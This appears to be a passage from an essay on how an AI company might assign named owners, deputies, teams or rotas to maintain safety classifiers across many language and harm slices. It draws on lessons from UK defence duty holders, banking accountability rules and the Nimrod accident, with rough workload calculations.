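DE&S, which buys and supports Britain's military equipment, uses formal letters to give named individuals authority over safety (DE&S, 2024). In its guidance, DE&S recognises a "significant risk" that work would stop if one of them could no longer do the job, so it tries to fill these posts quickly. While a post is empty, a more senior person may have to sign safety documents.

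Banks have a similar problem replacing responsible people, because the more carefully an organisation chooses them, the longer it takes to replace them. A firm can appoint someone to cover an unexpected absence for up to 12 weeks without the regulators' approval. Firms have long found this limit too restrictive, and Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SM&CR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that they asked the PRA to relax it.

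A rough calculation shows how much a deputy can help. Suppose owners stay for three years on average and the company takes three months to replace each one. A slice then has no owner for 3 months in every 39, or 7.7% of the time, so about 31 of the 400 slices would be without one at any moment. If each slice also had a deputy, with the same turnover but independent of the owner's, both would be missing only 0.6% of the time (0.077²), leaving about two slices with neither at any moment. In practice a deputy would help less, because a reorganisation or a round of layoffs can remove both people at once.

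A deputy also has to be able to do the job. The Defence Safety Authority considers the shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people the most serious obstacle to improving safety in defence. A company may struggle to find one suitable person to own a classifier for a language with few speakers, let alone a deputy as well.

### Faults that belong to nobody's slice

A system can fail even when every component works as its owner intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues that many accidents come from the way people and components interact, and that organisations are especially vulnerable where two people's responsibilities meet or overlap. Where they meet, each person may think the other is in control, and where they overlap, the two may make conflicting decisions.

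The Nimrod's fire hazard fell into a gap between the parties responsible for it. BAE left it unresolved, the project team assumed that BAE had finished, and QinetiQ was supposed to check but did not. In an AI company, one person might tune an input classifier to let doubtful messages through, expecting the output classifier to catch them. A colleague might relax the output classifier, expecting the input classifier to have caught them already, and both classifiers could still pass their own tests.

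Dividing a system among more people creates more boundaries. Twelve owners make 66 possible pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), and forty make 780. Most pairs will never need to talk to each other, but someone has to know which ones do.

The duty holder system reduces the problem by making one person responsible for an aircraft in use, including its maintenance, its crew's training and its safety case. Specialist engineers look after parts such as the fuel pipes, but no duty holder is responsible only for those parts. The AI equivalent would be an owner for self-harm risks who follows a Swahili message about self-harm through the input classifier, the model, the output classifier and the review queue. That person would test the whole path and settle disagreements between the people who maintain each part. Some gaps would remain between harms, for example when a message combines fraud with a threat.

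### How many slices can one person look after?

Having fewer owners means fewer boundaries but more work for each owner. If twelve people share 400 slices, each person has about 33. At two hours a month per slice, each owner would spend about 67 hours, or 40% of a working month, which might be manageable for someone with few other duties. At five hours per slice, the job would fill the whole month.

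The two-hour figure is a guess. In that time, an owner could read 60 borderline messages at a minute each, then spend the other hour checking test results and adding new expressions. That would leave no time for repairs, meetings with the owners of neighbouring parts or an emergency.

| Owners | Slices each | Hours a month at 2 hours per slice | Hours a month at 5 hours per slice |
|---|---|---|---|
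| 12 | 33 | 67 | 167 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

At two hours per slice, the total is 800 hours a month, or only about five full-time jobs. Finding people who know the languages is harder. Each of the 20 languages has 20 slices, so it needs 40 hours a month from somebody who reads it well. For twelve people to cover them all, eight would have to know two of the languages each. Hiring a part-time specialist for each language would take about the same number of hours and be much easier to arrange, but a part-time contractor is less likely to have the authority to delay a release.

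One solution is for the twelve employees to hold the authority and answer for the results while the language specialists do most of the checking. The employees would then need to understand the specialists' reports well enough to avoid the failure of the Nimrod project team, which Haddon-Cave said had "outsourced its thinking".

### The case for sharing

In the Meta (then Facebook) essay mentioned earlier, an engineer warns that once colleagues stop challenging the recognised expert, new ideas need approval from the person most attached to the old design. The engineer had worked at two companies that once led their markets, one in browsers for early mobile phones and the other in handheld organisers. Both organised themselves around maintaining their existing products. Individual ownership thrived at both, and neither adapted when its market collapsed.

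Two failed companies are weak evidence, since many firms in those markets failed regardless of how they organised their code. The essay also concedes that without individual owners, code is likely to age faster, often nobody enforces consistency, and engineers launch overlapping tools without maintaining them. A company building new products may accept those drawbacks, but they are a much bigger problem for a safety filter, whose value depends on its upkeep.

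The point about unchallenged experts does apply to safety, because someone who wrote an eval suite may be the last to admit that it has become too easy. Strong ownership can also stop knowledge from spreading, as Greiler and colleagues warned. A company can reduce both problems by letting anyone propose a change to a filter or add a test to its suite, while one person remains answerable for whether the filter works. Most of those who spoke to the PRA likewise thought individual accountability and a board's collective responsibility supported each other, although a few firms reported some tension.

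Percy and d'Avila Garcez would spread responsibility much further. They argue that it no longer makes sense to hold one product team accountable for an AI application, because it may depend on another company's model, which can change with little warning. They want each company in the supply chain to answer for its own contribution and to give its customers test results and guarantees they can enforce by contract. Independent auditors would check those claims, regulators and civil society would watch for harm after release, and users would be accountable for misuse.

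Spreading responsibility across institutions fits the way companies now build AI products, and no single employee could do all the work. It also resembles the Nimrod's safety case, in which a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser each had a defined role and none of them did the work properly. Percy and d'Avila Garcez have no trial or case study showing that their version avoids this. Much depends on whether each organisation has somebody who reads what the others send. Haddon-Cave calls such an organisation an "intelligent customer". A person has to do that reading, so this arrangement increases the need for named owners inside each institution.

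### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares four ways to look after the 400 slices. The hours are based on the invented figures above, assuming a deputy spends half an hour a month on each slice. The other entries are judgements.

| Arrangement | Speed of detection | If somebody leaves | Authority | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | Fast if the owner checks regularly, slow during absences | Nobody looks after the slice until a replacement arrives | Clear, if managers grant it | 800 hours |
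| Team | Varies, because each member may leave the checking to others | Others can take over | Often unclear unless one member decides | 800 hours, plus time to coordinate |
| Rota | Fast for alarms, slow for faults that raise none | Others can take over | Usually limited to emergencies | About 730 hours on call, mostly waiting |
| Owner with a deputy | Fast, including during most absences | The deputy takes over | Clear, if the deputy can act when the owner is away | 1,000 hours |

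Assigning an owner and a deputy looks best for routine upkeep, though it requires about one more full-time job than assigning single owners. Neither can be available every night, so a company would still need a rota of people who can switch off a dangerous feature overnight and who know which owner to call afterwards.

A company that could not afford 400 deputies could first appoint them for the filters that cover the most dangerous harms and for filters in languages that only one employee reads. It could leave the software that all the classifiers share to a team, since several people work on it every day and would soon notice if it broke.
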